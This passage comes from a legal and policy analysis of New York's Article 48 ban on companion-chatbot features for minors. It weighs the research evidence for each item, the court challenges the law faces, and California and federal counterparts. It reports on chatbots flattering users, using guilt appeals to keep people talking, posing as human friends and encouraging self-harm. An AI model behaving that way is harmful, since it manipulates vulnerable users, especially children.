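| (a), (b), (g): posing as human, as a friend or as sentient | Children aged 11 to 15 felt closer to a chatbot that talked this way and found it more human-like | A measure of later harm |
| (c): emotional appeals | Appeals at the moment of leaving kept adults talking | A test with minors |
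| (c): personal opinions | None | Any test |
| (d): flattery | Praise was part of the warm style that children preferred | A test of praise by itself |
| (e): unprompted emotional questions | None | Any test |
| (f): use of old personal information | An allegation in the Raine lawsuit | A test of memory or of the twelve-hour limit |
| (h): features added by regulation | None until a regulation names one | |
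| (i), (j), (l): promoting self-harm, secrecy or sexual content | Lawsuits, and for some of this content, testers posing as teenagers | How often it reaches real minors |
| (k): engagement above safety | Tactics that prolong conversations work on adults | A test in which engagement overrode a guardrail |

The bans on harmful content need the least support from research. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a 14-year-old to kill himself, and no ethics committee would allow one. These bans also take away little that users would miss, except in borderline cases such as dieting advice.

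Items (a), (b) and (g) have reasonable support. The evidence shows that human-like, affectionate language makes children trust a chatbot more and feel closer to it, and the lawsuits describe what can happen when a child trusts one that behaves badly. Researchers have not yet established whether closeness alone harms children when the chatbot otherwise behaves well. A legislature can sensibly act before they do, since a homework assistant is still nearly as useful when it stops claiming to care.

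The adult evidence behind the ban on emotional appeals is harder to apply to minors, though if anything it may understate the problem. In Robb and Mann's survey, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted advice from companions quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of older teenagers. In Kim and colleagues' study, younger children also trusted the warm chatbot slightly more. But trusting advice isn't the same as giving in to guilt, and nobody has compared how teenagers and adults respond to a chatbot that begs them to stay.

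The twelve-hour limit on memory has the weakest evidence behind it. None of these experiments varied what a chatbot remembered, let alone compared twelve hours with a day or a week. The closest survey result is that 24% of teenage companion users had shared personal or private information, but that raises a concern about what companies collect and keep, whereas item (f) restricts only what the chatbot uses. The limit also has some of the most serious drawbacks of any item, because it can stop a chatbot from taking account of an allergy or of last night's suicidal thoughts. It should at least have had an exception for safety.

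The ban on personal opinions is no better supported by evidence, but it does less damage because a chatbot can usually reword an opinion without losing much. The ban on unprompted emotional questions falls in between. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned to personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The trial tested the effect of topics that participants raised themselves, so it is weak evidence for or against banning unprompted questions.

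Supporters could reasonably answer that the features should be judged together because they work together. A single compliment is harmless, but a chatbot may do harm if it flatters a lonely boy every night, remembers his fears and says it loves him. That argument supports banning the combination, roughly as the January draft did by tying most of the list to simulated companionship. Senators later made each item a separate ban, so each needed its own justification.

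Better evidence will have to come from studies that follow teenagers over time. In 2025 Robb and Mann were still asking policymakers to fund research on the long-term effects of companions, and none of the four experiments measures those effects. The law itself could make such a study possible. If operators restrict chatbots in New York but not in New Jersey, researchers can compare teenagers in the two states before and after the change. That will work only if someone collects data before the restrictions begin and companies don't apply New York's rules everywhere.

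### What some teenagers could lose

Business groups opposed the bill mainly because of its effect on homework help and study tools. Some teenagers could also lose benefits they get from a chatbot's companionship, and supporters have found this objection harder to answer.

Social practice is the clearest example. In Robb and Mann's survey, 18% of all teenagers used companions to practise conversation or social skills, more than used them for emotional support, friendship or romance. Of those who used companions, 39% said they had applied skills from these conversations in real life, such as starting a conversation, giving advice or expressing emotions, and girls were more likely to say so than boys. The answers are self-reported, and nobody checked whether the teenagers' conversations had improved, but most parents would welcome a shy 14-year-old rehearsing how to ask to join a lunch table.

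Article 48 makes that rehearsal difficult. To play the classmates at the table, the chatbot has to speak as human characters, and item (a) bans that even when the user knows the chatbot is pretending. Robb and Mann recommended that technology companies support conversation practice for social anxiety, but the law that Common Sense Media then campaigned for has no exception for it. A compliant chatbot can still suggest opening lines or write a sample dialogue between two invented pupils, which is useful but doesn't let the shy teenager practise the conversation herself.

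Minors could also lose a private place to ask for help. Among the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 92% found it somewhat or very helpful, and 63% had told nobody about it. Some of them may have had no one they were willing to tell. In Robb and Mann's survey, 14% of companion users valued the lack of judgment, and 12% said they could share things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Earlier studies that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that companions can reduce loneliness because people feel heard.

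Supporters can reasonably reply that a teenager could still get advice from the restricted chatbot. If he says he is miserable, it can respond, suggest ways of coping and direct him to a counselor, but it can't pretend to be his friend. RAND's researchers also cautioned that the 92% may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users, so a high rating doesn't show that the advice was good. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use these chatbots, which suggests the chatbots weren't simply a substitute for doctors.

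Kim and colleagues' study does not settle whether children find a plain chatbot less helpful than a warm one. The researchers concluded that children found the two similarly helpful, which seems to strengthen the reply, but the warm version scored 4.29 out of 5 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88. That gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it was bigger than the gap for trust, which the researchers did count as a real difference. Children may also stop telling things to a chatbot they find cold.

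Robb and Mann argue more broadly that the potential for serious harm outweighs any benefits until companies redesign their products. That may be right for an app built around romance, where the possible harm is grave and a teenager can get most of the benefit in other ways. It is less convincing for a general assistant that plays a classmate for ten minutes. The evidence of benefit is mostly self-reported and short-term, but so is much of the evidence of harm, so it would be unfair to dismiss one while relying on the other.

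The ban is hardest to judge for the children in Kim and colleagues' study who preferred the warm chatbot. They got on worse with their families and were more anxious, so they may be the easiest to draw into dependence and have the fewest other people to turn to. The ban's value for them depends on whether they take their troubles to an adult or to nobody once the chatbot stops acting as their friend.

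## Judging whether the law can survive a court challenge

Nobody appears to have sued over Article 48 by early December 2026. The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade group that regularly sues states over internet laws and whose members include Google and Meta. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit over a different New York law on 13 November. The group's website listed 27 of its cases at the time, and none were about the chatbot ban.

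A company can challenge the law in federal court before the attorney general enforces it, as long as the company faces a credible threat of enforcement. A judge can then issue a preliminary injunction, which pauses the law while the case continues. The reports of a June start date give operators a reason to wait before suing, because a judge is less likely to rule quickly if the state doesn't expect to enforce the law in January.

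It also matters who sues. Masnick and Gellis report in *Netchoice stories* that in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, decided that the trade group NetChoice was the wrong party to assert the rights of children who use social media. Federal courts in New York are bound by the Second Circuit and need not follow that ruling. A trade group could still reduce the risk of a similar ruling by suing together with a teenager who wants the banned features or an adult who doesn't want to go through an age check.

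### Whether chatbot replies count as speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it protects listeners and readers as well as speakers. If it doesn't cover chatbot replies, New York needs only a reasonable basis for its ban, and most of the case against Article 48 fails.

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (AM 590 The Answer). She only declined to decide the matter before hearing the evidence, so the law firm Mintz (2025) overstated the decision when it called it the first ruling that AI output is not protected speech. She also let the company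 assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises her reasoning and suggests that defence lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again. The case settled in January 2026, before they could do so.

Courts are still hearing arguments about how the First Amendment applies to chatbots. In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University argued that the company could not use the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

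New York's best argument is that speech needs a person who means something by it. National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that Garcia's lawyers argued this and cited an old case about Blackie, a cat that could apparently talk. The judges in that case refused to consider whether anyone had violated Blackie's right to free speech, because a cat is not a person. By the same reasoning, a chatbot telling a child "I missed you" would not count as speech, because nobody at the company chose those words and nobody meant them.

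The challenger can answer that people choose the training, the instructions and the characters, and that the users are certainly people. The free speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in the *Garcia* case, that without protection the government would have almost limitless power over the information AI systems may provide. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gave the example of a law allowing chatbots to recognise only two genders.

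The challenger has the stronger argument here, mainly because of users' rights. A pupil who asks a chatbot about abortion or the war in Ukraine is looking for ideas, and it makes little difference to her whether a person wrote the reply. *Garcia* is also a weak precedent for the state because it was a private lawsuit about harm that had already happened, whereas Article 48 is a government list of things a chatbot may not say. A New York judge could avoid the issue by assuming the replies are protected and asking whether the state has justified the ban.

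### Whether the law regulates design or content

How closely a court examines a law depends on what the law restricts.

| Level of scrutiny | When it usually applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law restricts conduct or products, not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important aim, and not much more of a burden on speech than the aim requires |
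| Strict | The law restricts speech because of its message | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

States usually lose under strict scrutiny, so New York will argue that Article 48 regulates how a product behaves, not ideas. A restricted chatbot may still discuss any subject and report anyone else's opinion. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* when she allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI app but not over ideas or expressions within it. The New York State Senate's text uses the term "design features", which puts the law on the product side of that distinction, at least on paper.

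The twelve items themselves are harder to fit, because nine of them apply to what a chatbot can "generate", and most of those nine depend on what its words mean to the user. Item (d) stops a chatbot from overpraising a pupil's poem but lets it criticize the poem harshly. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that allow one view of a subject and forbid the opposite view.

A recent Supreme Court decision makes the label "design feature" less useful to New York. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the court ruled for a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. It treated her conversations with clients as speech even though Colorado called them treatment. NetChoice (2026) has already quoted the decision in a complaint about Minnesota's social media warning labels. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NetChoice argues that South Carolina's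 design code for websites controls both what speech sites present and how they present it. NetChoice could make much the same argument about Article 48.

#### Brown and the evidence of harm

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the challenger's strongest precedent. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and plays do, and that a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech for children. Role-play with a chatbot also uses characters and dialogue, so items (a) and (b) look vulnerable when a teenager knows the character is fictional.

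New York can argue that companion chatbots differ from video games because they can tell a lonely child that they love him and ask him not to log off. That difference matters only if the state has evidence that such behaviour harms children. In *Brown*, California admitted that it had no proof that playing violent video games directly causes harm to children. Its studies found small effects at best, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

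New York could use the Sixth Circuit's June 2026 decision to argue that its law can survive despite *Brown*. The court upheld, even under strict scrutiny, an Ohio law that requires parental consent for minors to use certain social media. Masnick and Gellis quote the majority as saying that Ohio had stronger evidence than California had in *Brown*, including findings by the US Surgeon General, and that the link between social media and minors' wellbeing was "neither novel nor implausible". Masnick, who thinks the decision is badly wrong, points out that the Surgeon General admitted in the report to having no causal evidence. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, concluding that Ohio's law could not survive strict scrutiny.

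If the Second Circuit took the same approach, New York could probably defend the bans on posing as a human or a friend. Children trust a chatbot more when it talks this way, and this plausibly leads some of them into dependence. Under a stricter reading of *Brown*, the state would have trouble because nobody has measured the later harm. The ban on personal opinions could fail under either approach, since no study has tested it.

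The state must also show that a narrower law would not work. A challenger would point to Article 47's reminders and crisis referrals, and to the bill's history. The January draft banned flattery only when it was put ahead of the user's safety, and it tied most of the listed features to simulated companionship. Senators removed those limits, so opponents can cite the draft as evidence that narrower wording was available. New York could reply that operators would have kept disputing whether a particular compliment endangered a child, but this does more to show that a broader ban is convenient than that it is necessary.

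The law has no parental consent exception, which could help either side. California's law let parents buy violent video games for their children, and the Supreme Court doubted that the state could think the games so dangerous if one parent's approval was enough. New York's law avoids that inconsistency, but it also overrules parents who want a shy child to practise conversations with a chatbot, which makes it harder to defend as support for parents.

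#### Moody and the whole-law challenge

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Technology companies now use this reasoning to challenge child safety laws. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* covers a case in which Meta argues that limits on personalised feeds for 13- to 17-year-olds interfere with its protected choices. A chatbot operator could claim at least as much protection for choosing its model's personality.

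New York can draw two responses from the same decision. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that if a company let an AI system decide what appears in users' feeds, its connection to those feeds might be too weak to count as expression. The court also made it difficult to strike down a whole law at once. A challenger must consider the law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. That would be difficult with Article 48, which has twelve items and covers romantic companions, general assistants and talking toys.

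A challenger would do better to contest specific prohibitions as they apply to specific products. A tutoring company that wants its chatbot to give opinions about novels would have a much stronger case than a trade group that asks a judge to strike down the whole law, including its ban on encouraging suicide.

### Whether the terms are too vague

A law can also be unconstitutionally vague. Due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to keep officials from inventing their own standards when they enforce it. Courts demand more precision from laws that restrict speech, because people who can't tell what is forbidden will also avoid speech that is allowed.

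The challenger's best argument is that the act's wording is too unclear for the penalty it carries. An operator risks up to $25,000 per violation for "flattery", which the act doesn't define, and Article 48 doesn't specify whether a single stray reply is enough to violate it. An unclear law often survives if it requires proof of intent, because someone who means to do what the law forbids can hardly complain of being surprised. Under Article 48, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the operator meant to break the law.

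New York's best argument is that these are ordinary English words and the Constitution doesn't require perfect clarity. A company whose own product plainly breaks a rule usually can't complain that the rule would be unclear for someone else, so the operator of a virtual girlfriend that begs teenagers not to leave would be a poor plaintiff. Attorney General Letitia James could also strengthen her position by issuing a regulation before anyone sues, such as one that narrows "flattery" to excessive or insincere praise. Federal judges consider an agency's narrower reading if the text allows it.

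The ban on "personal opinions" in item (c) is clearer than its critics suggest, because a reader can usually tell whether a sentence presents a view as the chatbot's own. Its main problem is how much harmless speech it restricts. "Flattery" and "sycophancy" are harder to apply because someone must decide whether the praise was deserved. If a chatbot praised a minor's poem, for example, the state would have to prove in court that the poem didn't deserve the praise.

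Some odd-sounding phrases in S 9051 are easier to defend in court than they look. The definition of "deceptive as to minors" refers to "credulous and unthinking minors". In a 1910 trademark case about toothbrushes, a federal appeals court in New York said that the law protects "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", and courts in the state have used the phrase in deception cases since. Lawyers can consult more than a century of decisions to help operators predict how the definition would apply.

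### Whether adults must prove their age

Adults in New York have to pass an age check to use the full version of a chatbot. The state's best precedent for this requirement is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In that case, the Supreme Court in June 2025 upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and treated the age check as an incidental burden on adults. According to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Arkansas for Restrictive Social Media Laws* (2025), the ruling was expected to lead to more age-verification laws.

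Article 48 burdens adults less than the Texas law in some ways. An adult who refuses the age check in Texas cannot see the website's pornography at all, while one who refuses in New York can still use the chatbot, but without twelve features. New York's fallback standard also requires one age-check option that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

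The challenger would answer that *Paxton* depended on the material being pornography that is obscene for minors. Minors have no right to see it, so Texas could keep it from them and check ages to enforce the rule. They do have a right to read most other things, including opinions and compliments. The Supreme Court has also long been wary of making adults identify themselves to receive lawful speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda addressed to them, because many would be afraid to ask. An adult who wants a romantic chatbot might also be afraid to send a selfie to an unfamiliar company.

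The age check can therefore survive only where the ban it enforces does. It is probably lawful for item (l), where *Paxton* applies almost directly. If the state can't stop a chatbot from giving opinions to 16-year-olds, it has no good reason to make a 40-year-old prove his age to hear them. The outcome is uncertain for bans that a court might uphold for minors because of new evidence, such as the ban on chatbots claiming human emotions, since *Paxton* doesn't settle whether a state may burden adults to enforce them.

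### The safest and most exposed features

The table estimates how each ban would fare against a well-chosen plaintiff.

| Feature | Main problem for the state | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| (l) Sexual content | The definition has no exception for works of serious value | Strong |
| (g) Deception about being a machine | It could reach fiction and debates about AI | Strong |
| (i) Promoting suicide, self-harm or drug abuse | "Endorse" and "promote" cover some protected speech | Fairly strong |
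| (j) Encouraging secrecy or isolation | It could reach sensible privacy advice | Fairly strong |
| (f) Use of old personal information | No evidence supports the twelve-hour limit | Fair |
| (k) Engagement above safety | The wording is garbled | Fair |
| (a), (b) Posing as a human or a friend | They cover fiction that the user knows is fiction | Uncertain |
| (e) Unprompted emotional questions | No study has tested them | Uncertain |
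| (c) Emotional appeals | The only behavioural evidence comes from adults | Uncertain |
| (c) Personal opinions | It restricts harmless discussion, with no evidence of harm | Weak |
| (d) Flattery | It is vague and favours criticism over praise | Weak |

Item (h) isn't in the table because a court has nothing to assess until James adds a feature by regulation.

The bans on harmful content carry some legal risk. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court considered the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. It upheld the state's ban on *assisting* suicide, even through words alone, but struck down the same law's bans on *advising* and *encouraging* it. By that reasoning, "facilitate" would be the verb in item (i) most likely to survive. New York has a stronger case than Minnesota because its law protects only minors and users whose age has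 not been checked. Few companies would also want to argue in court that a chatbot has a right to recommend suicide to a child.

Item (f) is easier to defend in court than the evidence for it would suggest. It restricts what data an operator may use, regardless of what the chatbot says, so a judge might treat it as a privacy rule and apply intermediate scrutiny. A challenger could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using pharmacy records for marketing. But the Vermont law singled out certain users of the data and certain purposes, which item (f) doesn't do. The state would still have difficulty explaining why item (f) has no exception for allergies or suicidal thoughts.

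A judge could block items (a) and (b) where the user knows the character is pretend and leave them in force elsewhere. New York has good reasons to stop a chatbot from convincing a 12-year-old that it is a boy in Rochester, but much weaker reasons to stop the same child from interviewing an imitation Frederick Douglass for a history project.

#### What the severability clause would save

Under the severability clause in Section 2 of the act, courts are to confine a ruling to the part of Article 48 they find invalid. The clause covers any "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part", so a judge who struck down the flattery ban could leave the other eleven items in place. New York courts also ask whether legislators would have wanted the rest of a law without the invalid part. That shouldn't be a problem here, because an amendment made each item a separate ban that doesn't depend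 on the others.

The clause could save the law if a judge struck down the age checks for adults. Section 1801 would still require an operator to keep the features from everyone it actually knows to be under 18. That would protect far fewer teenagers, because an operator could lawfully give the full version to anyone whose age it didn't know.

If a judge decided that the law wrongly covers general assistants, the judge could not exclude them by deleting a phrase from the definition of a covered AI companion. The judge would instead have to forbid the state from enforcing certain items against certain products, which would leave other operators unsure whether the ruling protected them.

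### NetChoice's two New York lawsuits

NetChoice sued New York twice in November 2026, and both cases could affect the chatbot law. The suit filed on 13 November challenges a law that requires social media platforms with potentially addictive features to show mental health warnings from 1 January. NetChoice argues that the law forces companies to deliver the state's message. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the complaint compares the law to a Colorado measure that a judge had blocked. Colorado has appealed that ruling.

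This case is a limited guide to Article 48, which mostly forbids speech instead of requiring it. But both laws treat users as minors by default. According to *Tech group challenges New York’s social media warning law* (2026), platforms must show the warnings unless they reasonably determine that a user is over 17. A ruling on whether New York may treat adults this way until their age is checked would also matter to chatbot operators.

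NetChoice's suit against the SAFE for Kids Act is the more important one. On 23 November the group asked the federal court for the Southern District of New York to block the act, whose rules on social media feeds begin on 25 January 2027. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), NetChoice objects to the state's control over which posts a platform shows, and says that adults would have to give up some privacy to keep their personalised feeds. The state says the law deals with feeds and notifications that keep children on platforms. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that the group also sued Vermont.

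NetChoice has a good but imperfect record in such cases. In another of its complaints, summarised by News From The States, it listed six states where courts had paused laws on social media use: California, Louisiana, Colorado, Arkansas, Georgia and Ohio. The Sixth Circuit has since reversed the Ohio ruling. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California also largely refused to block that state's limits on addictive feeds. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists the California law among those due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

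#### If a judge blocks the SAFE for Kids rules

Operators would still have to check ages if NetChoice won. Article 48 borrows its age-check methods from the SAFE for Kids Act, but section 1804 includes a fallback standard that applies *to the extent* that the borrowed rules are not in effect. If a judge blocked those rules before 25 January, the fallback would continue past that date, and operators would not have to meet the rules' detailed error limits or certification requirement.

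An injunction that covered only some companies would be more complicated. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges generally limit an injunction to what the winning side needs, so one for NetChoice might protect only its members. A small companion app outside the group would then have to follow the SAFE for Kids rules while Google followed the fallback. A NetChoice member could also argue that the rules are still "in effect", because an order against enforcing them doesn't repeal them, so the fallback doesn't apply to it. This argument wouldn't help the company much, because section 1801 would still require it to use a method those rules permit.

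The judge's reasons would matter more than the order itself. If NetChoice won because personalised feeds are protected expression, Article 48's age checks would be largely unaffected. If it won because adults shouldn't have to prove their age to reach lawful speech, the fallback in section 1804 would still cover a gap in the rules, but it would have the same constitutional defect, and a chatbot operator could cite the decision in a new lawsuit.

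### Federal law

Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when the two conflict or when Congress has reserved a subject for itself. An operator could base a preemption argument on either of two federal statutes, neither of which was written with chatbots in mind.

Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. This is why a social network is usually not liable for what its users post. The state has the stronger argument that chatbots fall outside this protection, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helps create the content, and a chatbot's reply is new text that nobody else wrote. An operator could argue that its model only recombines text written by other people and responds to the user's prompts. That argument is a little better for apps where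 users design the characters, since another user may have written the description of "Jake, 16, from Rochester", though the operator's model still writes what Jake says.

Relying on Section 230 would also weaken the operator's free speech case, because the operator would have to argue that the chatbot's replies are someone else's information under the statute but its own expression under the First Amendment. Lawyers can make alternative arguments, but judges notice when they conflict.

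COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires certain online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with its rules. An operator could argue that New York's law conflicts with COPPA, because COPPA lets a parent consent to a chatbot remembering a ten-year-old's dyslexia, while item (f) stops the chatbot from using that information the next day. New York can answer that an operator can easily obey both laws, because COPPA sets conditions for using children's data and doesn't give companies a right to use it. The operator's argument doesn't apply to 13- to 17-year-olds, whom COPPA doesn't cover.

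#### The executive order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force that would sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that Article 48 conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One argument the order suggests, that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, is weak against Article 48, which applies only to users physically in New York. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected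 farms were elsewhere.

The order told White House officials to draft a bill that would override state AI laws but not otherwise lawful protections for children. This exception covers only the proposed bill, so the many summaries that say the order exempts child safety laws are only partly right. The order contains no matching exception for the task force or the broadband money, so it doesn't prevent the Justice Department from suing New York. Such a suit would be politically awkward, however, because the administration would be challenging the kind of law that it told its own officials not to override.

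The order is particularly critical of state laws that make AI systems change truthful outputs. A government lawyer could make that criticism of the ban on using information about a child's allergy to warn her. But much of Article 48 has the opposite effect, because it stops chatbots from falsely claiming to be alive or in love.

#### Bills in Congress

Congress could override Article 48 much more easily than the president can. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after opponents objected, among other things, that it put child safety laws at risk. When Hochul signed S 9051, the Associated Press reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

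Members have since introduced narrower proposals. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in the House in September 2025, would suspend many state AI laws for five years. The SAFE Bots Act, also a House bill, would set national rules for chatbots used by minors and displace state laws on the matters it covers. The SAFE Bots Act is the more direct threat to New York because members can vote for it as a child safety measure. How much of Article 48 it would displace depends on how broadly judges read the "matters" it covers. A federal rule about telling children that a chatbot is a machine clearly overlaps with item (g), but it seems unlikely to cover flattery or a twelve-hour memory limit.

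Both bills will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the start date in Article 48. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them. A company counting on Congress to free it from the New York law will probably have to comply with it first.

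## How other laws handle the same problem

Most companies covered by Article 48 also have users in other states, where legislators have chosen different ways to protect children from chatbots. California began with requirements for disclosure and crisis referral in 2025, then added risk assessments, parental controls and audits in 2026. A bill in the US Senate would bar minors from AI companions. Several attorneys general have instead sued OpenAI under consumer laws that don't mention chatbots.

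### California's first law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechInformed. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general assistant probably qualifies, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it. But unlike New York, California exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and smart-speaker voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

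SB 243 works much like New York's Article 47. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

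Unlike either New York law, SB 243 expressly lets injured people sue, for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made each year, and a state office will publish data from the reports. The numbers will be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean that a chatbot has many distressed users or that it detects them reliably.

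### California's second law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Newsom thought this might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, and that he promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, then wrote a new bill with two colleagues, including Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243 (Padilla's office, *A Victory for Children*).

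Newsom signed the result on 10 September 2026. CalMatters and the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) both identify it as SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. LaCasse mistakenly calls it SB 3001, the number of a Hawaii law on AI disclosure and safety. GovBuddy's summary is also unreliable, because it describes a yearly risk assessment and a yearly public report by the attorney general, neither of which is in the final text.

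California's SB 1119 has a list of 14 behaviours, and much of it resembles New York's. A chatbot may not claim to a child that it is human or has emotions, express romantic interest, or discourage the child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern. California's list also covers behaviour that New York's doesn't mention, such as trying to diagnose an illness or asking a child to buy something to keep the relationship going. It doesn't ban personal opinions or unprompted questions about feelings.

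California's wording is easier to comply with than New York's in two ways. It bans only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so "good question" is almost certainly lawful. It also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the 14 behaviours, so a company that tested its chatbot carefully has a defence if the chatbot still gives one bad reply. Neither the vetoed bill's main test nor Article 48 makes that allowance.

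The default settings for children in California's law turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. Information needed to keep the child safe doesn't count as memory, so a chatbot may remember that a girl has a peanut allergy or talked about suicide last night. New York could have avoided the worst effects of its twelve-hour limit by including the same exception.

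Operators that admit children must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must act to reduce those risks. Independent auditors then check compliance, first by January 2029 and every two years after that. But operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This probably includes many makers of specialist companion apps, the products most likely to pose as a child's friend.

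California's age-check rules are less strict than New York's. An operator can apply the children's protections to everyone or rely mainly on an age signal that a phone's operating system or app store sends to apps. When California created that system in 2025, the signal was based on the age the account holder entered when setting up the device, with no proof required. DanvilleSanRamon reports that Governor Newsom has since signed a law revising the state's age-check requirements, so these rules may have changed.

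The attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Legislators removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, according to CalMatters' record of the earlier drafts.

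California's move from one law to the other appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The repeal has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most new California laws, but the replacement protections don't start until 1 July. In between, California operators would have to maintain a crisis protocol but would have no state duty to remind a 13-year-old to take a break.

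### Barring minors from companions

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and not licensed professionals, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

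The federal bill is not law. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 11 May, the latest step recorded in U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), and it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Passage looks unlikely because the two houses disagree about child safety bills in general. The House passed its own package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four rival proposals, including some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

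Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Business groups made the same complaint in New York. Senators later narrowed the GUARD Act's definition of an AI companion, but EFF says it is still unclear in borderline cases. EFF also objects that the permitted age checks, such as financial records or an age-verified app store account, depend on a user's real identity. New York accepts some checks that don't, such as face scans.

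A complete ban is easier to justify for chatbot toys, which young children can't evaluate and don't need. California has adopted a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reports. New York legislators passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys in June, according to MultiState, to give a task force time to study how the toys affect development.

### Suing under existing consumer law

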